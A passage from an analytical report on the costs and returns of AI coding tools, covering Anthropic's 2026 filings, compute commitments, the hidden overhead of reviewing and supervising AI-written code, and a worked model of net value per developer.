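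Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public, support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. It describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs. But *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a smaller total for all the company's computing, so the $9.7 billion must include salaries and other costs.

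Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the $8.9 billion leaves at least $6.5 billion of computing that did not serve paying customers. That would pay for about 47 training runs the size of the one in the example, and Anthropic released far fewer models than that in six months. Some of the $6.5 billion may have gone to free users or staff use of Claude, but research probably accounted for most of it.

For each dollar customers paid in those six months, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving them, 60 cents on research and development, and 30 cents on everything else, such as sales and administration. This adds up to slightly more than a dollar, so the company made a loss.

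### How much of its costs Anthropic recovers

Operating costs include research and training as well as serving, so comparing them with revenue gives a rough test of whether prices cover everything. The table combines figures from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, and Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*:

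| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Revenue as a share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of more than $8 billion | Under 37% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | 74% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million | 109% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million | 97% |

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's spending in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 customers were paying for nearly all of it. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter, but most of that was an accounting charge that doesn't affect whether its prices cover its costs. The charge arose because investors hold notes that will turn into shares, and the value of those shares rose with the company's valuation.

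Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to two items. Demand was higher than the company had planned for, so it spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. The company would have broken even if the short-term capacity had cost 11% less. Without the donation charge, revenue would have been about 109% of costs.

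The company made $2.5 billion in the quarter by its preferred measure of profit, which leaves out donations and employees' pay in shares (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Pay in shares is a real cost to the existing owners, though, so the 97% is a better guide to whether customers cover the full cost.

These accounts cover the whole company, including customers who use Claude for chat or legal work. Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on what AI companies disclose, point out that Anthropic has not published how many tokens it sells or what each one costs. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate whether coding tools alone cover their costs. Coding could be more or less profitable than the rest of the business.

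Later quarters may also be hard to compare with these. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and will spread those costs over time, so the same use of chips could produce a different profit in a given quarter.

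### Paying for the next model

A supplier can report a quarterly loss even if none of its models lost money. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $3 billion the following year, after the cost of serving it. If the supplier spends $5 billion that year on the next model, it reports a $2 billion loss even though the old model earned three times its development cost. The supplier's future then depends on whether the new model brings in more than $5 billion.

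Anthropic's figures resemble this example. In the first half of 2026 it had about $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving its customers, probably more than it spent on everything in 2025. This comparison overstates what the 2025 models earned, because some of the money came from models from early 2026.

The supplier also has little time to recover its spending. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models less than six months old in September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped developing models, its costs would fall at once, but its customers could soon move to a rival's newer model. Research is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-time investment, and prices that covered only the cost of serving the models would not keep the company in business for long.

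### Do flat fees cover heavy use?

List prices for tokens include a large margin for research. Anthropic spent only about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which matches the 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. So flat-fee coding plans are not necessarily subsidized, as people often claim, just because heavy users get far more tokens than their fee would buy at list prices.

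A hypothetical subscriber pays $200 a month and runs the earlier forty-request job 500 times on Opus 5.5. Her tokens would cost $670 at list prices, $470 more than her fee. If serving costs 15% of the list price, however, the supplier spends only about $100 on her use and does not lose money serving her. At that rate, her fee would cover the serving cost of nearly 1,000 jobs a month.

The accounts also suggest that subscribers as a group cover what they cost to serve. Business customers who pay by use brought in about $13.1 billion of the first half's $16.3 billion, according to Kahn. The remaining $3.2 billion is more than the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving all its customers, subscribers included. This holds only if Anthropic counts all of its subscribers' use in the $2.4 billion, and it doesn't show that subscribers pay a full share of the research.

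Some individual subscribers almost certainly cost more to serve than they pay, particularly when computing capacity is short. A company that has to buy extra computing at short notice pays more to serve each additional job than it does on average, which is a good reason to limit how much subscribers can use in any five hours. GitHub decided to charge for Copilot by use after the cost of serving it had nearly doubled, which suggests that at least one large supplier found flat fees hard to sustain.

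### If the subsidy ends

Anthropic would have needed about 3% more revenue to break even in the third quarter. If it had raised every price by that much and customers had used just as many tokens, the $1.34 job would have cost $1.38. To make an operating profit of 20% of revenue, it would have needed 29% more revenue, and the job would have cost $1.73.

Even the larger rise would make little difference to the earlier comparison with engineers. An attempt at a one-hour task would cost about $47 instead of $43, since most of that cost is the engineer's checking. In 2025 Anthropic would have had to charge at least 2.7 times as much to break even, so a buyer who tested the tools then had much more reason to worry that the price was artificially low.

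Competition may lower prices instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is slightly more than the operating loss, although the lower prices probably also led customers to buy more. Lorica expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to put further pressure on prices because they are a cheaper option for at least some of companies' work.

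In an extreme case, competition could push prices down to the cost of running the models. The $1.34 job would then cost about 20 cents, but suppliers would have nothing left for the research that today's prices help fund. Buyers would gain at first but might lose later, since better models seem to have contributed more than practice to the growth in developers' output.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that public shareholders will demand steadier profits, and that this will affect the prices business customers pay and how the company packages its products. Forrester sells advice to those customers, but there is already one sign of such a change. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend in exchange for lower token prices. These deals protect a firm against price rises,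 but it has to keep paying even if its developers' gains fade or a rival AI company cuts its prices.

### Commitments and borrowing

Suppliers must decide how much computing to buy well before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not it fills the seats.

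By November, Anthropic had signed commitments worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, to be paid over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports an estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments outside that total. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined the seven largest deals in the October filing, worth $630 billion, and found that the company could not cancel about 70% of that amount. Many of its customers, however, can cut their spending with little or no notice.

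About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within a year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, so it cannot meet those payments from sales unless sales grow. Computing took about 58% of revenue in the third quarter. For the $70 billion to take the same share, revenue would have to grow by about 25% every quarter for a year. It grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. This calculation may overstate the growth needed, because some of the $70 billion may buy equipment that will last for years, and the long-term contracts should replace expensive short-term ones. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover a year of weak sales.

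Anthropic's accounts also leave out risks that its partners carry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, sell its models to their own customers, and help finance it. If one of them charged Anthropic too little for computing, some of the real cost of a token would appear as lower profit at the cloud company.

In late November 2026, the Bank of England raised a wider version of this concern, describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to the Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Such financing makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. A financial shock could leave suppliers unable to pay for new models, but the existing models and data centers would remain, and suppliers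 short of customers might sell spare capacity cheaply. The most exposed buyers would be those who had prepaid a supplier that failed or had built their work around one supplier's tools.

### Energy and emissions

The price includes the electricity that runs the chips, because data centers pay for their power. It usually leaves out the damage that carbon emissions do to other people, and any rise in neighboring customers' electricity bills when a data center strains the local grid.

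If each chip in the 69-million-hour training run, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours. At 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would emit about 39,000 tonnes. Valuing the damage at $200 a tonne would add nearly $8 million, or 6%, to the run's $140 million cost. The percentage would be similar for serving customers on the same chips, so on these assumptions emissions would rarely change whether a coding task is worth doing.

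Total electricity use matters more than the amount used per task. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centers used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030. These figures include computing unrelated to AI, as well as AI used for purposes other than coding.

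## What does the organisation spend beyond the bill?

The bill covers tokens, but a firm also pays for the hours its staff spend on the tools, and that cost is hidden in ordinary salaries. At $120 an hour, Ord's rate for an engineer, one extra hour a week costs about $520 a month. That is more than twice the $200 at the middle of Anthropic's range for an average developer's use of Claude Code.

*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a review of what researchers and practitioners have written on the subject, uses the term "oversight burden" for the effort of checking, repairing and integrating what the AI produces. The review's sources discussed this burden more than any other hidden cost. How often people discuss a cost says little about its size, though, and few studies measure hours directly:

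| Overhead | What researchers have mostly recorded | Hours per developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reviews, comments and time to merge | No |
| Supervising agents | What developers say they check and find hard | Only total time spent with AI tools |
| Learning | Interviews, training days | Yes, for one organization |
| Administration and spending control | Requests for higher spending limits | No |
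| Security | Individual cases, counts of flaws | No |
| Coordination | Shifts between coding and managing projects | No |

### Review at the company that doubled its output

The most complete data on code review comes from the customer-support company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output. He and colleagues found that by April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

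The company coped mainly by handing review to software. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human review also became lighter. People left a written comment on 39% of pull requests before and 21% after, and they approved most of the rest that they looked at without a word. Because the total had tripled, these shares mean roughly the following for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

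| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

So people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person looked at rose ninefold.

He and colleagues did not record how long reviews took. If a review with comments takes half an hour, such reviews took about 4.1 hours per developer per month in early 2025 and 4.7 in April 2026. Commenting on 39% of the larger April 2026 total would have taken 8.6 hours. By this estimate, the company avoided nearly four hours of reviewing per developer per month, worth about $470.

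The company also faced delays in merging code. Pull requests it had labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers taking longer. Among pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to finish before the rise in volume, at least 114 hours at the peak and at least about 73 hours in 2026. Careful review had not returned to its old speed by 2026, and overall delays fell because fewer changes went through it.

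AI use does not seem to have let more bad code through. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week after merging an AI-labeled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than busier only with repairs.

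These checks would catch code that breaks quickly, but they would miss a security weakness that nobody has exploited yet, or code that will be hard to change next year. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and that may take longer when fewer people read the code. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, which an automated reviewer does not do. He and colleagues regard the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a slow one.

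The shift to automated review therefore saves time now but may create work later. The saving is probably real for routine changes. The company could estimate how much of the remaining saving is real by asking people to review a random sample of the changes that skipped human review. Checking one in twenty would add only about five reviews to the 211 in the table.

Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations and found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. The rate also fell for pull requests with no sign of AI use. Wordier code could explain part of the decline, since it may add lines without giving reviewers more to comment on.

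### More work for the most experienced

The overhead can fall on someone other than the person who uses the tool. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened after GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot in June 2021, which officially supported five programming languages. It compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects written mainly in those languages with Microsoft-owned projects in other languages, from a year before the preview to a year after.

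Projects in the supported languages added 18% more lines of code and received 4% more pull requests than expected. For the same number of pull requests, contributors had to add 2.4% more follow-up commits before the projects accepted the work.

The extra output came from less experienced contributors. The quarter of people who had committed least in the year before the preview made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, the core contributors, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core contributor did about ten more reviews and made about 164 fewer commits a year.

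Those two figures do not fit together well. The lost commits are about a sixth of a core contributor's yearly total, or two months' work, so each extra review would have had to take about four working days to account for them. Some of the drop probably has another cause. People who have had a very busy year tend to do less in the next one, and quiet people tend to do more, with or without Copilot. The comparison group corrects for this only if the researchers compared busy people with equally busy people, which their equations leave unclear. They also could not see who used Copilot. The study is better evidence that reviewing shifted toward experienced people than of how much of their time it took. The version of Copilot it covered was an early form of autocomplete.

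### Supervising as a kind of work

Developers also spend time directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes before any colleague reviews the result. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) call these three tasks "supervisory engineering work". They surveyed 158 professional engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, and 95 answered both times.

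In both surveys, 84% said that AI had improved their productivity. Among those who answered twice, 77% gave the same rating, and nobody came to think that AI had made them less productive. But the share who said AI had worsened at least one of three aspects of their daily work rose from 14% to 27%, though this rise comes from only about a dozen people. The three aspects were how quickly they got feedback, how much mental effort the work took, and how well they could concentrate without interruption. Ratings for feedback improved, while ratings for the other two worsened by amounts that could be chance.

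Both surveys left out engineers who had given up on AI, so the 84% describes people who kept using it. Most participants used Copilot or ChatGPT, which needed less directing than agents do. The survey asked about time spent on six traditional tasks, such as writing and testing code, but instructing the AI was not one of them. Engineers could therefore report the time they saved but had nowhere to report much of the time they spent supervising the AI.

 

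*Knowledge Activation* (2026) has the closest figure to a count of supervision hours. It cites a 2025 survey of about 5,000 people by DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, in which the median developer spent two hours a day working with AI tools. Those two hours include productive work, so they are an upper limit on supervision time and give little indication of the typical amount.

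Sonar (2026), which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that they spent about 24% of their week on "toil", meaning tasks that are frustrating or sap productivity. BetaNews' *Developers don’t trust AI-generated code* puts this at 10 hours a week, regardless of how much developers use AI. If that is right, checking and rewriting AI code has replaced older kinds of tedious work without adding to the total. But Sonar also reports that 38% of the developers said AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's code, though the company benefits when firms worry about this.

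Supervision time also depends on how carefully people check. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey about working with coding agents, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only a quarter of the 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they read every line of AI code before running it. Nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though the careful readers reported this less often. A team can therefore cut its supervision hours by checking less, but it spends some of the saved time on debugging later.

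Reviewers also divide their time differently when checking AI code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight review activities by the time each took. Running the code ranked about sixth for pull requests written by people and about fifth for those written by AI. These rankings don't show whether total review time went up.

### Learning without time to learn

Training is the only overhead with a usable figure in hours. For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers at a large software company, pairing each frequent Copilot user with an infrequent user from the same team. Frequent users had used it on a median of 33 days over about two months, and infrequent users on a median of 5.5 days. When the tool failed, frequent users tended to split up the task or rephrase the request, while infrequent users were more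 likely to go back to working by hand.

One developer's part of the company set aside three to five days a semester for learning. If a semester is half a year, that comes to 24 to 40 hours, or roughly 1 to 1.5 hours a week, though some of that time may go to subjects other than AI. Miller and colleagues also suggest giving one or two experts on each team 10% of their time to help the others. In a team of eight, that would take another half an hour to an hour per person per week.

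Many of the developers had no time to learn how to use the tools, because their managers expected faster work now that the tools were available, and deadlines were tighter. Miller and colleagues call this the "Productivity Pressure Paradox". Training could also be a burden. One developer sometimes received more than ten invitations to AI sessions in one week and felt like skipping them all.

The interviews cannot show how much output developers would gain from protected time. Both members of each pair had the same manager, so pressure from management cannot fully explain why one used Copilot six times as often as the other. At the customer-support company, most of the gain came within a month of a developer's first use, which suggests that willing users can learn enough fairly quickly. But learning continues as tools change. In Vella and Blincoe's surveys, 82% of the engineers changed their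 set of tools within six months, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9.

Using AI may also reduce what developers learn from their work. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an Anthropic trial in which engineers worked with a software library that was new to them. Those who used AI were slightly faster, though the difference could be due to chance, and scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Engineers who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it write code.

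The trial measured how much people learned in one sitting, so it does not show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. Its result matters most for junior staff, who will need debugging skills to supervise AI later. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that bought Copilot also hired fewer junior engineers. Some of these firms may therefore end up short of people who can check the AI's work.

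### Longer days

Developers may be doing some of the extra work in their own time. He and colleagues measured working time from the timestamps on commits, pull requests and reviews. After developers adopted AI, the average time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes, from 4.7 hours. They were also active about one more day a month. The share of activity far outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%, and active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month.

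The longer days and the extra day add up to about three and a half hours a week. This is an upper limit, because a developer who opens more pull requests leaves more timestamps even if she works the same hours.

Scientific American reports two other studies with similar findings. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that staff at one US technology company took on more tasks, worked faster and worked longer hours after adopting AI, although the company had not required them to use it. Some wrote prompts during lunch and meetings. Multitudes, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 500 developers and found that merged pull requests rose by 27.2% and commits outside normal hours by 19.6%. Because merged pull requests rose more, out-of-hours work may not have become a larger share of the total, though commits and pull requests are different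 units.

Salaried developers usually get no extra pay for these hours, so the hours affect the firm's accounts only if people become exhausted, make more mistakes or leave. Neither study measured those effects in money.

### Administration, security and coordination

The remaining overheads are harder to measure in hours. According to InfoQ (2026), the DORA team argues that the main cost of AI has moved from running the models to governance, meaning checking output, changing how teams work and training staff. The team bases this on a 280-fold fall in the price of inference between late 2022 and late 2024, but that fall was for a fixed level of performance, and companies' bills have risen since.

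Controlling spending probably takes little time. When Databricks had a single monthly limit, between 500 and 1,000 engineers reached it each month and had to ask for more. If each request took the engineer and a manager a combined half hour, the total would be 250 to 500 hours a month, or at most 15 minutes for each of the company's thousands of engineers.

Security work can fall on people who never chose to use AI. Xu and colleagues cite curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. The curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after AI-generated reports with no useful information had overwhelmed its reviewers.

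The evidence on coordination is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which Copilot increased the time open-source projects spent coordinating the integration of new code. In a Harvard Business School working paper described by Scientific American, open-source developers with AI spent less time managing projects and more time coding, partly because they needed less help from others. Both findings could be true if developers talk less before they write code and more when they combine it. The Berkeley researchers saw something similar inside a company, where engineers had to help colleagues finish programs that AI had only partly built.

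## When do the gains exceed the costs?

An employer can weigh these costs against the gain by working out both for one developer over one month:

*net value = p × g × W − B − w × H − D*

*W* is what the developer costs the firm each month, including taxes and benefits. *g* is the rise in her output as a fraction of what she would have produced without AI, and *p* is the pass-through, the share of that rise that ends up in finished software. *B* is the tool bill, *H* is the hours of overhead from her use of the tools, *w* is the cost of an hour, and *D* is the cost of later rework. The firm pays set-up costs, such as initial training and security checks, only once, so it subtracts them from the total over all the months.

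Suppose a developer costs $10,000 a month for 160 hours of work. AI raises her output by 20%, and half of that increase ends up in finished software, so the extra software is worth $1,000 a month. The firm pays $200 for tokens, $375 for six hours of overhead and $100 for rework. That leaves $325 a month, so set-up costs of $1,300 would take four months to recover.

### Pricing the extra output

The term *p × g × W* values extra software at what it would have cost to produce by hand. This is reasonable if the firm would otherwise have hired someone to do the work, or if AI lets it hire fewer people. The estimate is too high if the extra work consists of what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have paid for at the old price, and too low if a new feature brings in far more revenue than it cost to build.

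*W* also covers design, meetings and mentoring, so a developer who opens 46% more pull requests has not done 46% more work overall. Pass-through corrects for part of this gap, because finishing software takes more than writing code.

It is easy to count the same hour twice. If a developer spends Friday afternoon checking AI code, she opens fewer pull requests that week, which already lowers her measured gain. *H* should therefore include only hours that the measured gain misses, such as a colleague's reviewing time or work beyond the normal day. Similarly, if AI code from February slows the developer down in September, the September gain already reflects that, so *D* should include only repairs that other people make or that come after the measurements end.

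### The company that doubled its output

The customer-support company that set out to double its output offers the best data for a worked case. According to He and colleagues, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests rose to 44.3, about 1.7 times as many as in July, which implies a starting figure of about 26. In April the company therefore spent $814 more per developer than in July and got about 18 more pull requests, or roughly $45 of tokens for each additional one.

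That figure leaves out Cursor fees, which the company was paying in July but probably not in April, since it had dropped Cursor by then. Its tool spending may therefore have risen by less than $814. The figure also leaves out reviewers' time, which makes the added pull requests look cheaper than they were, and it is based on the assumption that the spending produced all of them.

The full calculation uses a developer cost of $15,000 a month for 160 hours, or about $94 an hour. This is plausible for a high-wage country, since Jellyfish puts a junior American developer's salary at about $12,500 a month. The value of *g* is He and colleagues' main estimate, 46%. The company kept no record of what it shipped, so *p* comes from Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data. There, agents working alongside the developer raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, which makes *p* 20/65, or about 0.31.

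The gain is then worth about $2,120 a month. After the $856 bill, about $1,270 is left, which would pay for 13.5 hours of overhead. Over twelve months, the surplus before overhead and rework is about $15,200 per developer. The table changes one assumption at a time, with amounts rounded to the nearest $100:

| Twelve months, per developer | Value of the gain | Tool bill | Left before overhead and rework |
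|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | $25,500 | $10,300 | $15,200 |
| Gain vanishes after month two, bill continues | $4,200 | $10,300 | −$6,000 |
| Output gain of 14% instead of 46% | $7,800 | $10,300 | −$2,500 |
| Pass-through of 0.1 | $8,300 | $10,300 | −$2,000 |
| Pass-through of 0.5 | $41,400 | $10,300 | $31,100 |
| Developer costs $3,000 a month | $5,100 | $10,300 | −$5,200 |

The 14% is the lower of He and colleagues' two stricter estimates. It averages over the whole period, including months when the company spent much less, so combining it with April's bill probably understates the return. Still, the tools could clearly pay for themselves or lose money, depending on the statistical method.

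### Which input matters most

Pass-through matters most because firms know least about it. A 10% fall in *p*, *g* or *W* would cut the monthly surplus by about $212, or 17%, while a 10% rise in the bill would cut it by 7%. But a firm can look up *W* and *B* in its accounts and estimate *g* from its own records, whereas few firms measure how much of the extra code becomes finished software. Chen and Stratton's data from 718 firms are consistent with any pass-through from pull requests to finished work between zero and about a half. In the main case, the bill alone exceeds the gain once *p* falls below about 0.12.

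The $6,000 loss makes persistence look more important than it is. If the gain fades as quickly as it did in the Cursor projects, the firm loses money mainly by continuing to pay. A firm that stopped paying after month two would keep a surplus of about $2,500, less its set-up costs. Heavy use is expensive when it continues after the gain has gone, and rewarding employees for using tokens encourages this. If the firm pays for the full year, the gain has to last almost five months to cover the cost.

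The cost of a developer matters a great deal when comparing countries, because Anthropic's token prices do not fall with local salaries. For a developer who costs $3,000 a month, the gain is worth about $425, half the bill, and the firm would lose money even with no overhead. With the other inputs unchanged, a developer has to cost about $6,050 a month for the tools to break even.

The AI bill matters less when salaries are high. A 29% price rise would have given Anthropic a 20% operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. If suppliers raised prices by that much, the main case would still show a net gain of about $1,020 a month.

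Overhead could use up much of the surplus. In a JetBrains staff survey that Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues analyzed, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. That is about seven hours a month, or about half of the 13.5 hours that the main case allows. These hours belong in *H* because the recipient loses them rather than the sender. The survey also covered material other than code.

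The longer days at the customer-support company, up to three and a half extra hours a week, could matter even more. Paying for all of those hours, about 15 a month, would wipe out the firm's surplus. An employer can therefore record a profit that would disappear if the developers' unpaid time were counted.

The surplus is also much smaller at a more typical firm. Pull requests rose by about 8% at DX's median customer, which would be worth about $370 a month on the same assumptions. Jellyfish found that the average user cost $248 in May 2026. That leaves about $120 a month, which an hour and a quarter of overhead would use up. The gain and the cost come from different firms, so the comparison only shows that a small gain leaves little room for error.

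### What the next dollar buys

The main case returns an average of about $2.50 for every dollar spent on tokens. This average is a reason to use the tools but not to spend more on them, because the first dollars may have bought most of the gain. A firm deciding whether to raise its budget needs to know the marginal return, which is the return on the next dollar.

Jellyfish's *Is "tokenmaxxing" cost effective?* (2026) compares developers at 200 companies by their token spending in the first quarter of 2026. The lowest-spending fifth used about $3 of tokens each and merged 11 pull requests, while the highest-spending fifth used $1,822 and merged 23. The highest-spending fifth therefore spent an average of $79 per pull request, though Jellyfish reports $89.32, probably because it averaged the data differently. The marginal cost is higher, at about $152 per pull request, because the highest-spending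 fifth spent $1,819 more than the lowest and merged 12 more pull requests.

Even $152 could be worth paying. A developer who is paid $15,000 a month and merges 11 pull requests a quarter costs about $4,100 per pull request. Applying the same pass-through gives a value of $1,260 each. The tokens would therefore cover their cost if they caused only about an eighth of the gap between the two groups. But the groups contain different people, and the heavy spenders may have been more productive anyway.

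Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, deal with that problem by comparing each engineer with herself. They matched the weekly tokens and commits of 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks in the summer of 2026. In weeks when an engineer spent twice as much as usual, she made about 10% more commits, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. They also converted earlier findings to a common scale:

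| Comparison | Extra output with ten times the spending |
|---|---|
| JetBrains, same engineer in different weeks | 35% (range 7% to 109%) |
| JetBrains, different engineers | 30% |
| Jellyfish, groups of developers by usage | about 40% |
| Vendor data reported by TechCrunch | 100% |
| The company that doubled its output | at most 76% |

All five agree that output rises far less than spending. To see what this means for a budget, suppose output grows in proportion to *B^e*. The next dollar then brings back

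*p × e × W / B*

dollars of value. In the JetBrains data, *e* is 0.13. The output measure is commits, so *p* should be Demirer and colleagues' pass-through from commits to releases, which is 0.19 for agents. With a developer who costs $15,000 a month, the next dollar brings back $1.85 when the bill is $200, but only 43 cents when it is $856. The break-even bill is about $370 a month, and the uncertainty in *e* alone puts it anywhere between about $90 and $910.

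A firm could therefore gain from its tools overall and still lose money on the last few hundred dollars of each developer's bill. This calculation combines evidence from different companies, and the JetBrains engineers chose when to spend more. The true return is higher if they relied on agents most in weeks of difficult debugging, which produce few commits, and lower if they did so in weeks of easy work.

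Commits also leave out a lot of what engineers do with agents. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to about two-fifths of token spending does not vary with the week's commits. In the JetBrains survey, technical staff had used the agent for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, most often data analysis, brainstorming or research. Most said it had saved them time that week, a median of 10 hours. At $94 an hour, that would be worth about $4,100 a month, nearly twice the gain in the main case.

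That figure should be discounted heavily because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. When asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% of the JetBrains respondents chose experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value. Some of that work will produce value later, but nobody has measured how much.

### Cost per merged pull request

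Token cost per merged pull request, which some vendors present as a measure of return, can be misleading about whether the spending pays off. It is easy to calculate, and a sudden rise may be a sign of a caching fault or a runaway agent.

In an invented example, a developer merges 10 pull requests a month using $10 of tokens, or $1 each. After she starts using agents heavily, she merges 14 a month using $400 of tokens, or about $29 each. Her token cost per pull request has risen almost thirtyfold, but if each pull request is worth $150 to the firm, she produces $600 of extra value for $390 of extra tokens. At the customer-support company, the token cost per pull request rose from about $1.60 to $19, which by itself doesn't show whether the company was better or worse off.

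The cost per pull request counts every pull request, including those the developer would have written without AI. At the customer-support company, the $856 bill is $19 for each of 44.3 pull requests. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, only about 14 of them were extra, at $61 each. A firm should compare that $61 with the value of an extra pull request, which is about $152 after pass-through in the main case. If a developer costs $3,000 a month, the value falls to about $30.

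Agarwal and colleagues found further problems with dividing spending by output. In a week with twice her usual commits, an engineer uses only about 1.2 times as many tokens, so her tokens per commit fall by 40% and she looks more efficient just because she had a productive week. Of the 34 engineers in the top tenth for tokens per commit in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were still there in even-numbered weeks. The ratio also jumps when a supplier releases a model that uses more tokens, and engineers used about 45% more for the same number of commits in weeks on a newer model. A developer can also improve her ratio without benefiting anyone by splitting one pull request into three.

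Jellyfish's first-half report for 2026 goes further and subtracts the cost from an assumed value:

*net value per user = (revenue per pull request − cost per pull request) × pull requests*

By this formula, the heaviest users create the most net value when a pull request brings in more than about $69, and the lightest users do when it brings in less than $37. The main case is above the higher threshold, and the $3,000 developer is below the lower one. But few firms know the revenue from a single pull request, because customers buy whole products. The formula also leaves out review time, and because it compares different developers, it may attribute differences between people to token use.

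*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) recommends measuring the total cost of each delivered feature, including the cost of bugs that reach customers. It simulates teams of people and agents and finds that spending half as much on tokens as a developer costs can be sensible when the agents are capable, bugs cost little and the project moves fast. In other projects, the best teams spend less. The teams that spent the most on agents relative to people had the least capable agents, and those teams beat a team of people alone in fewer than half of the scenarios. The simulation shows how the costs interact under given assumptions, not what real teams achieve.

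Cost per feature is harder to track than cost per pull request, because someone has to define a feature, assign people's time to it and trace later bugs back to it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot's dashboard now shows simpler figures, namely AI spending per developer and as a percentage of payroll, alongside pull requests per month. In the main case, the tools cost 5.7% of payroll. That percentage helps with budgeting but doesn't measure how much finished software the spending produces.

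### A cheap tool in a low-wage firm

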